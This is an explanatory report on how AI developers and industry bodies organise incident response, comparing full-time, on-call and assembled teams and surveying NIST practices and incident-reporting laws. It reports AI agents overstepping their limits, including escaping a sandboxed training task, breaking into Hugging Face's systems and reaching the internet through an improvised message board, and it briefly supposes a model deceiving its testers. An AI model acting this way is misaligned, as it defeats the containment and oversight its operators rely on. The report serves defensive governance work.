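# Standing or ad hoc: how AI developers and industry bodies organise incident response

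## What an AI incident is and what responding to one involves

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes the limits its operator set. Incident response is the work of containing, investigating and recovering from such an event once someone has identified it. Computer security departments have done this kind of work for decades, and AI developers have adopted much of their vocabulary.

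A case from September 2026 illustrates a response from alert to restart. On Sunday the 20th, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was training an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools. The task was a search exercise without internet access, but the agent reached a public chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began work on the alert three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic stop that should have ended the run did not trigger, and staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any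 use of them with tools. This was the company's second such pause, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. Engineers added two independent layers of blocking, and the company decided not to resume training the model in question. OpenAI described the return to training in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, just under five weeks after the alert.

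A person was looking at the problem within 20 minutes, but the run still went on for more than two hours. Much of the work needed in that gap is organisational. Somebody must judge how serious the alert is, and response teams usually do this with severity levels, which determine who gets called and how quickly. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found similar cases that its monitoring had graded as less severe than it expected. It also found that an agent's failure to get its answer was sometimes taken as a sign that the agent had never got out.

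Someone must also be reachable outside working hours, such as on a Sunday. An on-call rota is a schedule of staff with other jobs who must answer an alert within a set time. In its technical report on an earlier incident, OpenAI described a system that pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI published that rule 25 days before the September run, which lasted about five times the 30-minute limit. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it may not apply if an alert is initially graded as less severe.

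Responders need a playbook, which sets out the steps for handling one type of incident. OpenAI revised its intervention procedures after September. Responders also need someone who can decide whether to stop when they disagree. Fire services and many technology firms give that job to an incident commander, who directs the response until it ends, regardless of their usual rank.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

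The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) attempts to distinguish three activities that people in the field often conflate. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing, in its terms, is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It happens before any particular event and in several directions, and it stops quickly if participants fear that what they disclose will bring them a penalty or help a competitor. For example, one developer might warn its rivals about a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share this kind of information.

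Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body that an event above some threshold has occurred. A law or an order usually requires this one-way notice, although companies can also report voluntarily. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI informed law enforcement and other government authorities, a spokesperson said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

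Incident response is operational work that people do in real time, often without knowing what they are dealing with. In the Hugging Face case, it meant stopping the test the models had been working in, then blocking that test from running at all, and rebuilding the affected machines.

The distinction matters because a company or regulator can have one of these and lack another. The Forum warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them. Reporting can even interfere with the response, because the people who could analyse the causes are likely to be the same people still trying to contain the incident. A deadline that assumes this analysis is finished will also produce unreliable reports.

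The Forum thinks the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams should lead the response, with the exact composition depending on the nature and severity of the incident. It adds that response "benefits substantially from advance preparation and designated internal teams". That is plausible, but the Forum offers no cases or figures to support it and does not specify whether members of a designated team would also have other duties.

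### The stages of a response

The usual description of incident response comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Its response guide dates from 2004 and reached a third revision in 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the guide began as help for organisations building a new response function, while the latest revision treats response as an integral part of a security strategy. The traditional life cycle has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies regrouped the work for AI developers under five headings (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report) and listed ten voluntary practices under them, which the National Law Review summarises.

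The response to the July incident was less orderly than the sequence of phases suggests. A security tool at OpenAI raised the alert on Sunday, July 19, and responders began stopping the tests that day. By July 23 they reported having shut down all work with the family of models chiefly involved and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later they stopped all training of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29 they found and shut down one more little-used copy from the same family. Recovery was still incomplete on August 26, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared. Some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run remained on hold.

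A response can include a few hours in which minutes count, then weeks of slower work as investigators keep finding new things to contain. People who set aside their normal work for a night may not get back to it for a month. The decision to restart also belongs to different people from the decision to stop. An on-call engineer can end a run, but according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices allow it to resume only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

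### Target, tool or source

Who needs to respond to an AI incident depends on the part the AI system played in it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories: attacks on an AI system, and harm from the use or failure of a system whose security has not been compromised. The second category covers both misuse and malfunction, but these need such different responders that it helps to separate them. That gives three kinds of incident, in which the AI system is the target of an attack, a tool someone misuses, or itself the source of the harm.

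When the AI system is the target, attackers may try to steal a model, poison its training data, or compromise the software around it. OpenAI had a near miss of this kind in April 2026, after attackers infected a widely used open-source library, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Security engineers already know how to trace an intruder, revoke stolen credentials and rebuild machines, but some of their methods have to change. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that every phase of the traditional life cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

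Misuse can occur while the developer's own systems are working normally, with no intruder for a security engineer to remove. Raunak and Cihon give the examples of a criminal who uses a model to help create a biological weapon and a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts. Misuse analysts handle these cases by looking for patterns across accounts, judging what a user is trying to do and cutting off access. In the weapon case, they would also want a biologist's help.

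In some incidents, the AI system itself causes the harm, with no attacker or malicious user involved. These include ordinary malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions or a system that fails while running critical infrastructure. They also include control incidents, the kind that has most occupied developers since July.

The US government defined "control incident" on October 16, 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US agencies now use for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains that an executive order of September 29 told them to change the term, and that it covers the same technologies. Under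 the agencies' definition, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" and thereby compromise an explicit or implicit policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to set the bounds of the task or to ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

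An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies count an action as instructed if the agent is obeying orders that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), or if someone deliberately trained the model to misbehave on a secret cue. They treat both cases as attacks on or through an AI system, and only an agent's own departure from its task counts as a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga objects that this distinction leaves a gap for affected organisations, which face the same damage either way. Mitiga sells to such organisations, but the objection is valid.

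A second difficulty with the definition is that responders often cannot apply it until late in an incident. Hugging Face at first blamed its July breach on an outside party's AI agent. OpenAI's first alert concerned unusual account activity on its own systems, and its staff did not see a connection to Hugging Face until the next day. The same event was an attack for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI, but neither company knew this at the start. A team that brings in only the specialists for the kind of incident it thinks it has will sometimes bring in the wrong ones.

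Something like this may have happened at OpenAI earlier that month. In late May an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 the company opened a security incident over an outage that agents had caused. The security team fixed the weaknesses it found, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and OpenAI concedes that it did not recognise the wider implications for containment and alignment (whether a model's aims match what its developers intend). Alignment researchers might have read the signs differently. But an internal team had already seen them in May, so poor communication could equally have been the cause, and more expertise on the response team would not have fixed that.

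The case for involving alignment and training researchers is stronger at the later stages. Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services. They also noted that investigators struggle to reproduce what an AI system did, because it can behave differently under similar conditions (summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). Recovery is even harder if the model was still in training. Under the October practices, developers should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. A security engineer can restore a server from a clean copy, but won't necessarily know what a given change to training will teach a model to hide.

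### Who takes part

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run their models and lead the response when one is involved in an incident. Outside responders provide skills or independence. In July OpenAI's lawyers retained the security firm CrowdStrike, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed how the models had behaved. Industry bodies such as the Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI write common guidance and share information between competitors. The Coalition's *AI Incident Response* (2026) includes playbooks and a section on training response teams. Government agencies publish standards, receive reports and, in serious cases, coordinate with the developer.

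Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, according to TechRadar. About half involved actions that reached an outside party. Serious cases are still rare relative to the volume of testing. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A developer therefore needs people who can act within minutes, with skills rarely found in one department, even though they may not be needed in a given month. Should AI developers and the industry bodies they share keep permanent teams for this work or assemble people for each incident? How can firms without a military chain of command make either arrangement work?

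## Standing, on-call and assembled teams: the forms and how to tell them apart

A standing team exists between incidents, with permanent members, duties and authority. The members of an ad hoc team are chosen after an incident begins and return to other work when it ends. Many real arrangements fit neither definition well. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer gets an alert because it is her week on the on-call rota. Her ordinary job is building training software, but she was scheduled before anything went wrong, has a playbook to follow, and may have permission to stop a training run without anyone else's approval. Whether she counts as "standing" depends on whether one gives more weight to her ordinary job or to these advance arrangements.

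The phrase "standing or ad hoc" mixes four separate questions:

- Are the members permanent, or does someone pick them once the incident has started?
- Is incident response their only job?
- Do plans and tools exist beforehand?
- Does authority exist beforehand, or must the responders ask for it?

The answers can vary independently. Permanent responders may work without written procedures. The *CSIRT Handbook* (2003), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) that work this way. They rely on existing staff to pass on what they know, and their reliability depends on how each member understands the job. One company may have thorough playbooks but nobody assigned to carry them out. Another may employ a full-time team that needs a vice-president's approval to disconnect a server.

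Keeping the questions apart also resolves some disagreements. People who expect a standing team to be faster may be thinking of responders who already have permission to act, while those who think it wasteful may be objecting to paying people to wait. An on-call rota whose members can stop a run on their own authority might satisfy both groups.

### Five forms

The table gives the usual answers for the main forms. A particular company's arrangement could differ.

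| Form | Members permanent? | Response their only job? | Plans and tools beforehand? | Authority beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time team | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Usually, within its remit |
| Core-and-reserve team | Yes: a permanent core and a named reserve | Only for the core | Yes, and the reserve trains with them | Yes, held by the core |
| On-call rota | Yes, but they take turns | No | Usually | Varies from none to the power to stop work |
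| Outside responders on retainer | The firm is fixed, the individuals often are not | Yes, but for many clients | Their own tools, with limited knowledge of the client's systems | Only what the contract grants |
| Team assembled from nothing | No | No | No | No, beyond each member's normal rank |

Even the members of a full-time standing team do other work. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (revision 2, 2012) advises employers to give responders other tasks, such as research and running workshops, and to consider rotating people in and out, because the work burns them out. A full-time team also does not necessarily contain incidents itself. In a review of existing teams, the Software Engineering Institute (2003) found some whose staff spent the day reading intrusion-detection logs and passed any alert to another department.

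In a core-and-reserve team, a small permanent core calls in specialists, named and trained in advance, when it needs them. At an AI developer, the reserve might include an alignment researcher, an engineer who knows the training system and a biologist. NIST notes that teams often benefit from bringing in technical specialists temporarily. If nobody chose those specialists beforehand, that part of the response is ad hoc, even if the core is permanent.

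An on-call rota has no core team. Authority varies more in this form than in any other, because some companies only require the person on call to answer, while others also let that person act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts requires a response and makes pausing the default.

A retainer secures outside responders in advance. NIST found that organisations often refuse to let an outside firm make operational decisions, such as taking a web server offline. One common solution is for the outsiders to supply data and recommendations while employees decide. Outside firms may know more about forensics than the client's staff, and they can spot an attack they have already seen at another customer. But they know less about the client's systems, and unless the client keeps them up to date, they have to guess how to treat each incident. This is probably a bigger handicap at an AI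 developer than at an ordinary company, since few outsiders have worked with the systems developers use to train their largest models.

Even an ad hoc team has some authority, because its members keep the authority of their normal jobs. For example, the team can stop a research run if the head of research happens to join the call, but it may have to wait if she is on a flight.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

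Computer security specialists have been naming and classifying response teams since the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in November 1988. The worm led directly to the creation that month of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In 1992, after a surge in attacks launched from Australia, three universities there asked the federal government to fund a national team. When the government refused, they decided to build one anyway and looked for the money in their own budgets, according to the Software Engineering Institute. By 2003 there were hundreds of such teams around the world.

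The Software Engineering Institute says a team must handle incidents to be called a CSIRT. It compares such a team to a fire department, which may also inspect buildings and teach fire safety, but whose emergency work gives it first-hand experience and earns the public's trust. By this standard, an industry body that only publishes guidance does not have a response team, even if its staff are permanent. A team can meet this fairly low standard by repairing systems on site, giving advice over the phone, or coordinating the work of others, so two organisations that both claim a "response team" may offer quite different services.

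Under the Institute's framework, every team also needs to define what it does, whom it serves (its "constituency"), where it sits in the organisation, and whom it cooperates with. A corporate team's constituency is usually the company's own system administrators and users, while a coordination centre may serve other response teams around the world.

The standard team models mostly concern the last two of those questions. The Software Engineering Institute's *Resources for Creating a CSIRT* lists a 2003 handbook by Georgia Killcrece and three colleagues, *Organizational Models for Computer Security Incident Response Teams*, which compares the models' advantages and disadvantages. A central team handles incidents for the whole organisation. In a distributed model, separate teams each cover a division or a site. A combined model has both a central team and responders in the divisions. A coordinating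 team advises other teams but usually cannot give them orders.

NIST adopted the central, distributed and coordinating models in 2012, and referred readers to the Institute's handbook for more about coordinating teams. It recommended a central team for small organisations and those with most of their computers in one place, and distributed teams for large organisations or distant sites. It also said that distributed teams should belong to a single coordinated body, because several of them may see parts of the same incident. Something similar happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board.

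None of these models determines whether a team is standing or ad hoc. A distributed team could consist of full-time responders in every division or of engineers who take turns on call. The coordinating model is the most relevant to one of the four questions, because a coordinating team may be permanent and full-time but has no authority over the people who contain the incident. Coordinating teams matter mainly for arrangements between companies.

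NIST also distinguished three staffing models, in which a company uses its own employees, outsources part of the work, or outsources all of it. Full outsourcing usually means a contractor's team working at the client's own site, and NIST thought it most likely where a company needs a full-time team but lacks enough qualified employees. So a company could have a standing team with no employees in it except the person who oversees the contractor. NIST said that under every model an employee should be in charge of incident response, with at least one designated alternate.

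The question of whether members should be full-time comes up only later in the guide, as one factor in choosing a model, alongside cost, morale, expertise and round-the-clock availability. NIST thought most organisations need that availability, but said it typically means someone can reach a responder by phone, which a rota can provide.

### What revision 3 changed

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a third revision, replaced the 2012 guide and dropped its catalogue of team models. It explains that the details of response change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a single fixed document to keep up. It also treats the separate response team as an idea from a time when incidents were relatively rare, narrow in scope and usually over in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent,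 recovery often takes weeks or months, and the work involves lawyers, software developers, press officers and outside suppliers.

The revision therefore replaces its predecessor's list of team types with a list of roles. Incident handlers may be on staff, on contract, or "available when needed" from a parent company, a business partner or the police, and many organisations combine these arrangements. Nelson and colleagues still discuss distributed teams, but only in a sentence or two, suggesting that a large organisation with several teams run them as a federation with common procedures and training.

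This is more an argument against leaving everything to standing teams than against having them. Nelson and colleagues still call incident handlers critically important, but argue that they depend on many other people. That is true whether or not the handlers are permanent, and an organisation could follow the revision with any of the first four forms in the table.

The history also fits AI developers only partly. Their serious incidents are still rare, as computer security incidents were when NIST wrote the earlier guide. But their responses, like those Nelson and colleagues describe, can be long, as OpenAI's was in July and August. It is hard to keep full-time responders busy when incidents are rare, and if each one lasts for weeks, other departments will struggle to spare the people they have lent. Neither version of the guide was written for this combination, which makes the mixed forms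 more attractive than they would be for an ordinary company.

NIST stopped classifying teams, but the two versions largely agree that organisations should settle responders' authority in advance. In 2012 NIST wanted every organisation's policy to state whether responders may confiscate or disconnect equipment. Nelson and colleagues recommend documenting all response roles and giving each person or outside party the authority the role requires. They accept that leaders may keep the decision on drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service. Contracts with outside responders should specify what those responders may do themselves, such as deactivating a service immediately to contain an incident.

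### Four hard cases

NIST compares part-time incident response teams, which it also calls "virtual", to volunteer fire brigades. When an emergency occurs, someone contacts the members quickly and those who can help do so. The members of a village fire brigade have other jobs, but few people would call it ad hoc, because it has a roster, an engine, regular drills and officers who take charge at a fire.

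Some corporate teams are less prepared than a volunteer fire brigade, though. A mailing list of willing engineers has the same uncertain turnout but lacks the brigade's equipment and drills. Turnout is also the main difference between a volunteer model and an on-call rota, which requires a particular person to answer. NIST suggests that part-time teams have an existing group, such as the IT help desk, receive reports, make the initial checks and then alert the responders. At an AI developer, the staff who review monitoring alerts could do the same job if they can reach someone able to act.

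A hospital's resuscitation team, which treats patients whose hearts have stopped, is harder to classify. In many hospitals its members are doctors and nurses from different wards who carry a pager for one shift, and some may never have worked together. They gather for a single emergency and then return to their own patients, as an ad hoc team would. But the rota selected them before the patient collapsed, the equipment is already on a trolley, and the team leader can give instructions without asking the patient's usual doctor. The positions are permanent, even though the people in them change every few hours. This suggests that the question about membership should be whether the organisation knows, before an incident, who will come. Whether near-strangers work together as well as an established team is a separate, empirical question.

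The most important case for AI developers is a security team whose remit doesn't include model behaviour. Such a team could be full-time, well equipped and able to disconnect any machine in the company. But if researchers discovered that a model in training had learned to deceive its testers, without accessing any system it shouldn't, the incident would fall outside the team's remit.

It is unclear whether this is the security team's problem. Nelson and colleagues take their definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 federal law. It covers events that unlawfully endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, and actual or threatened violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. An agent that breaks into another company's servers clearly qualifies. The deceptive model may not, and a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions probably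 doesn't. In May 2026, Nelson set out how NIST might update the guide for AI and listed three roles for an AI system in an incident: the victim or target, a deceiver (writing better phishing messages, for instance), and a force-multiplier for attackers or defenders. His list did not include a model that departs from its task with no attacker involved. NIST and its partner agencies covered that case in October with their definition of a control incident, but a company that wrote its team's remit before then may well have left it out.

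More than twenty years ago, the Software Engineering Institute observed that teams without a clear mission waste effort, often in the middle of a crisis, working out whether and how to react. The full-time security team would probably have this problem with the deceptive model, since it is in much the same position as a newly assembled team. Its members must first establish that the incident is theirs, then find people who understand the training run, then get its owner's permission to stop it, although they already know one another and have somewhere to work. A team can therefore be standing for one kind of incident and ad hoc for another, so a company that says it has a standing team should also say which incidents the team covers.

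The Institute recommends a mission statement of three or four sentences, backed by senior management. As part of the remedy, a company could add model behaviour to this statement in an afternoon, but adding people who can investigate such behaviour would take longer.

The final case is a plan that names an incident commander, a deputy and a dozen specialists, and gives them the power to stop a training run, but that nobody has ever rehearsed. It does as well on the four questions as the volunteer brigade: the members are known, the plan and the authority exist, and only the full-time job is missing. Most people would still rightly trust the brigade more, because nobody knows whether the deputy remembers her role or whether the commander's login can stop the run. In September 2026, an automatic stop at OpenAI did not trigger.

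NIST recommended in 2012 that organisations test their procedures before distributing them and train the people who will use them. Nelson and colleagues likewise describe periodic exercises as a way to check that procedures are accurate. The unrehearsed plan shows a weakness in the four questions, which cover whether something exists but not whether it works. The question about plans and tools should therefore get a "yes" only if the people named in the plan have used them in an exercise or a real incident. Until then, the company has little reason to believe that its responders can do their jobs, even though it has settled who they are and what they are allowed to do.

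### Which features make a capacity standing

Two of the four features seem essential: the organisation must know beforehand who will respond, and those people must already have the authority to act on that kind of incident. If either is missing, the organisation has to create it during the incident, which is what "ad hoc" ordinarily means. The long gap between review and shutdown at OpenAI in September suggests that knowing who will respond is not enough on its own.

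Rehearsed plans and working tools largely determine how good a response capacity is, but they do not make it standing. A team picked on the morning of an incident is an assembled team, even if it uses a playbook that somebody else wrote and tested.

Full-time work is the least important part of the definition of "standing", although it is the feature people most readily associate with the word. It affects cost and may affect skill and speed. It also gives someone time to maintain plans and run exercises between incidents, which members of a rota can easily neglect in favour of their normal jobs. But a team must have the power to act to count as a standing capacity. A rota can be one if its members have that power, while a full-time team without it is only a standing group of advisers. The same test applies to an outside firm on retainer. Unless the contract lets the firm act, the standing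 part of the arrangement is the employee who can authorise action when the firm calls.

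## What AI developers have disclosed and what rules ask of them

Some developers have described their response arrangements in far more detail than others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers using evidence collected up to November 2025. Its survey for the comparison asked about incident response, and the comparison includes replies on this from two of the developers, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

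OpenAI replied that it had formal response plans for key areas of its operations, including protocols written for AI safety incidents. It listed thresholds for escalating a problem, response leads, and on-call rotations across several functions, and said that its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy staff coordinated closely. So OpenAI had a plan and an on-call roster before July 2026, possibly with a permanent core if the response leads had no other job. OpenAI did not say in its reply whether anyone on the roster could stop work without asking first.

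The company also cited a real use of one of its tools, which is better evidence than a written plan. It said it could quickly return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide, and that it had done so within the previous year, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

Z.ai's reply was more specific. The company said it could roll back a deployed model globally within 12 hours and that, in the past year, it had tested a full rollback and held at least one live emergency drill or simulation. Its written plan set a threshold for triggering an emergency response, named an incident commander and included a duty roster covering all hours. For each type of risk, such as biological or cyber, it had contacts at the relevant government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for reaching them.

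Z.ai's arrangement is also an on-call rota. As described, it is the closest in the comparison to a standing capacity, because it has a named commander and the company has rehearsed it. The contrast with OpenAI may be partly due to format, though. Z.ai's answer lists capabilities it confirmed, while OpenAI's is a description that the Institute shortened, so the absence of a drill from OpenAI's printed reply is weak evidence that it held none.

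Both replies are mainly about models already in use. Rolling back a chatbot or switching off its web access protects customers. Z.ai had also tested these steps on models it used internally. But neither company mentioned stopping a training run or test because an agent had broken out of it, which OpenAI has since had to do twice.

### The other developers

The Institute recorded "No information found" for serious incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The entry concerns procedures for reporting incidents, so a company that received it may still have responders. OpenAI, for example, described its response staff.

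Most of what the Institute did find at these companies concerns telling others about risks. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, one of the security tiers in its safety policy. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with the authorities if one of its models posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Meta published quarterly reports on abuse of its social platforms, but the Institute found none about its most capable AI models. The Institute also found no evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies.

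Anthropic and Google had also published accounts of how criminals and state-backed groups tried to misuse their models, and Anthropic reported how many accounts it had banned. This work probably requires permanent staff who search for misuse every week, so both companies probably have something like a standing team for misuse. That doesn't show who would respond if one of their own agents broke out of a test.

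It is therefore unclear from this evidence whether any of the four companies has a standing or an ad hoc response to control incidents. The same is true of Microsoft, which is not among the eight developers compared. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Institute lists only legal duties. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content promptly, correct the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. The Institute notes that these rules are not directly about catastrophic risks.

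### Laws and codes already in force

California's SB 53 is the first US law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains.

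These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. The framework must outline the company's incident response systems, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. A company could presumably meet that duty by describing a full-time team, a rota, or a plan to assemble people when an incident occurs.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report need only describe the incident, give its date and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model. If there is an imminent threat, the developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Center for AI Safety's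 *AI Safety Newsletter #63* specifies that the threat must be of death or serious injury.

Many of the events that have worried developers in 2026 may fall outside these duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only under another part of the definition.

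The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must track serious incidents by watching outside sources such as news reports and research papers, and must give users and third parties a clear way to report problems. They have between 2 and 15 days to notify the authorities, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

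A European report has to cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the corrective actions and the root cause. Someone on an on-call shift could file the brief Californian notice, but the European series of reports needs a person who stays with the case for months, even if most of the responders have gone back to their usual jobs. That person doesn't have to be a full-time responder, but a company that disbands its team without assigning the case to someone is likely to have trouble with the later reports.

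New York's RAISE Act also requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. An auditor could check whether the people named in a response plan know their roles, if the audits extend that far.

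### Bills in Congress

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on December 2, 2026. A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

Two of the pending bills date from July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish a framework that includes incident response and to report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their governance and monitoring, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

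Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the bill and a December floor vote, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in place, but ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also expand incident reporting, and Obernolte has not yet signed on to it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

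The second bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals more directly with incident response. It would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The developer would have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

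The sponsors, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the bill, but the draft is dated July 13, six days before OpenAI's first alert. The bill might not have applied to the breach, because it excludes events during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and during "other structured testing". For this reason, Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* treats the breach as a warning about what such systems could do, and not necessarily as a case that would have triggered the bill's powers. Arguably, the red-teaming exclusion would not cover the breach, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the draft does not define structured testing, so it is unclear whether the bill would have applied.

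In a CNBC interview on August 6, Lieu was still pressing for the bill to pass this year (republished by Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

Moran had already proposed a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June. The bill would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it, and would let them file a first notice and add to it later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Letting companies report in stages partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that early deadlines produce unreliable analysis. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

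The main reporting deadlines compare as follows.

| Rule | Status | Time allowed for a report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for an imminent threat of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Applies to signatories | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers | Proposed | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed, June 2026 | 7 days from discovery |
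| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed, July 2026 | 15 days from becoming aware |

One argument against making such rules too punitive is that companies may hide weaknesses if they expect a report to bring penalties or an unwarranted shutdown. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, raises this concern in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses it, because regulators would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but a company that reported an incident would also give the government grounds to order a shutdown.

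### The ten official practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 fit that year's events better than any of these laws, because the agencies wrote them for training and testing. The National Law Review expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

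The first two practices concern preparation. Under the first, developers should have technical controls, including a quick way to block or terminate an agent, and should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their configuration. The second covers organisational readiness, which includes scoring the severity of incidents, running drills, opening channels for outsiders to report problems, and working with independent auditors. Developers should also assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, although one assessment can cover several runs.

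Each of these readiness measures depends on someone being assigned the job in advance. A company can't run a useful drill without knowing who would respond, and a reporting channel is little use if nobody reads it at weekends. But the practices, as the National Law Review summarises them, do not specify a full-time team or a number of people, and staff on a well-organised rota could carry out every measure.

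The next two practices deal with detection. Developers should define the limits of what each agent may do, monitor it at several levels, and plant "canaries", which are traps that raise an alert if an agent goes outside those limits. They should also test their own monitoring by attacking it, and make sure agents cannot interfere with it.

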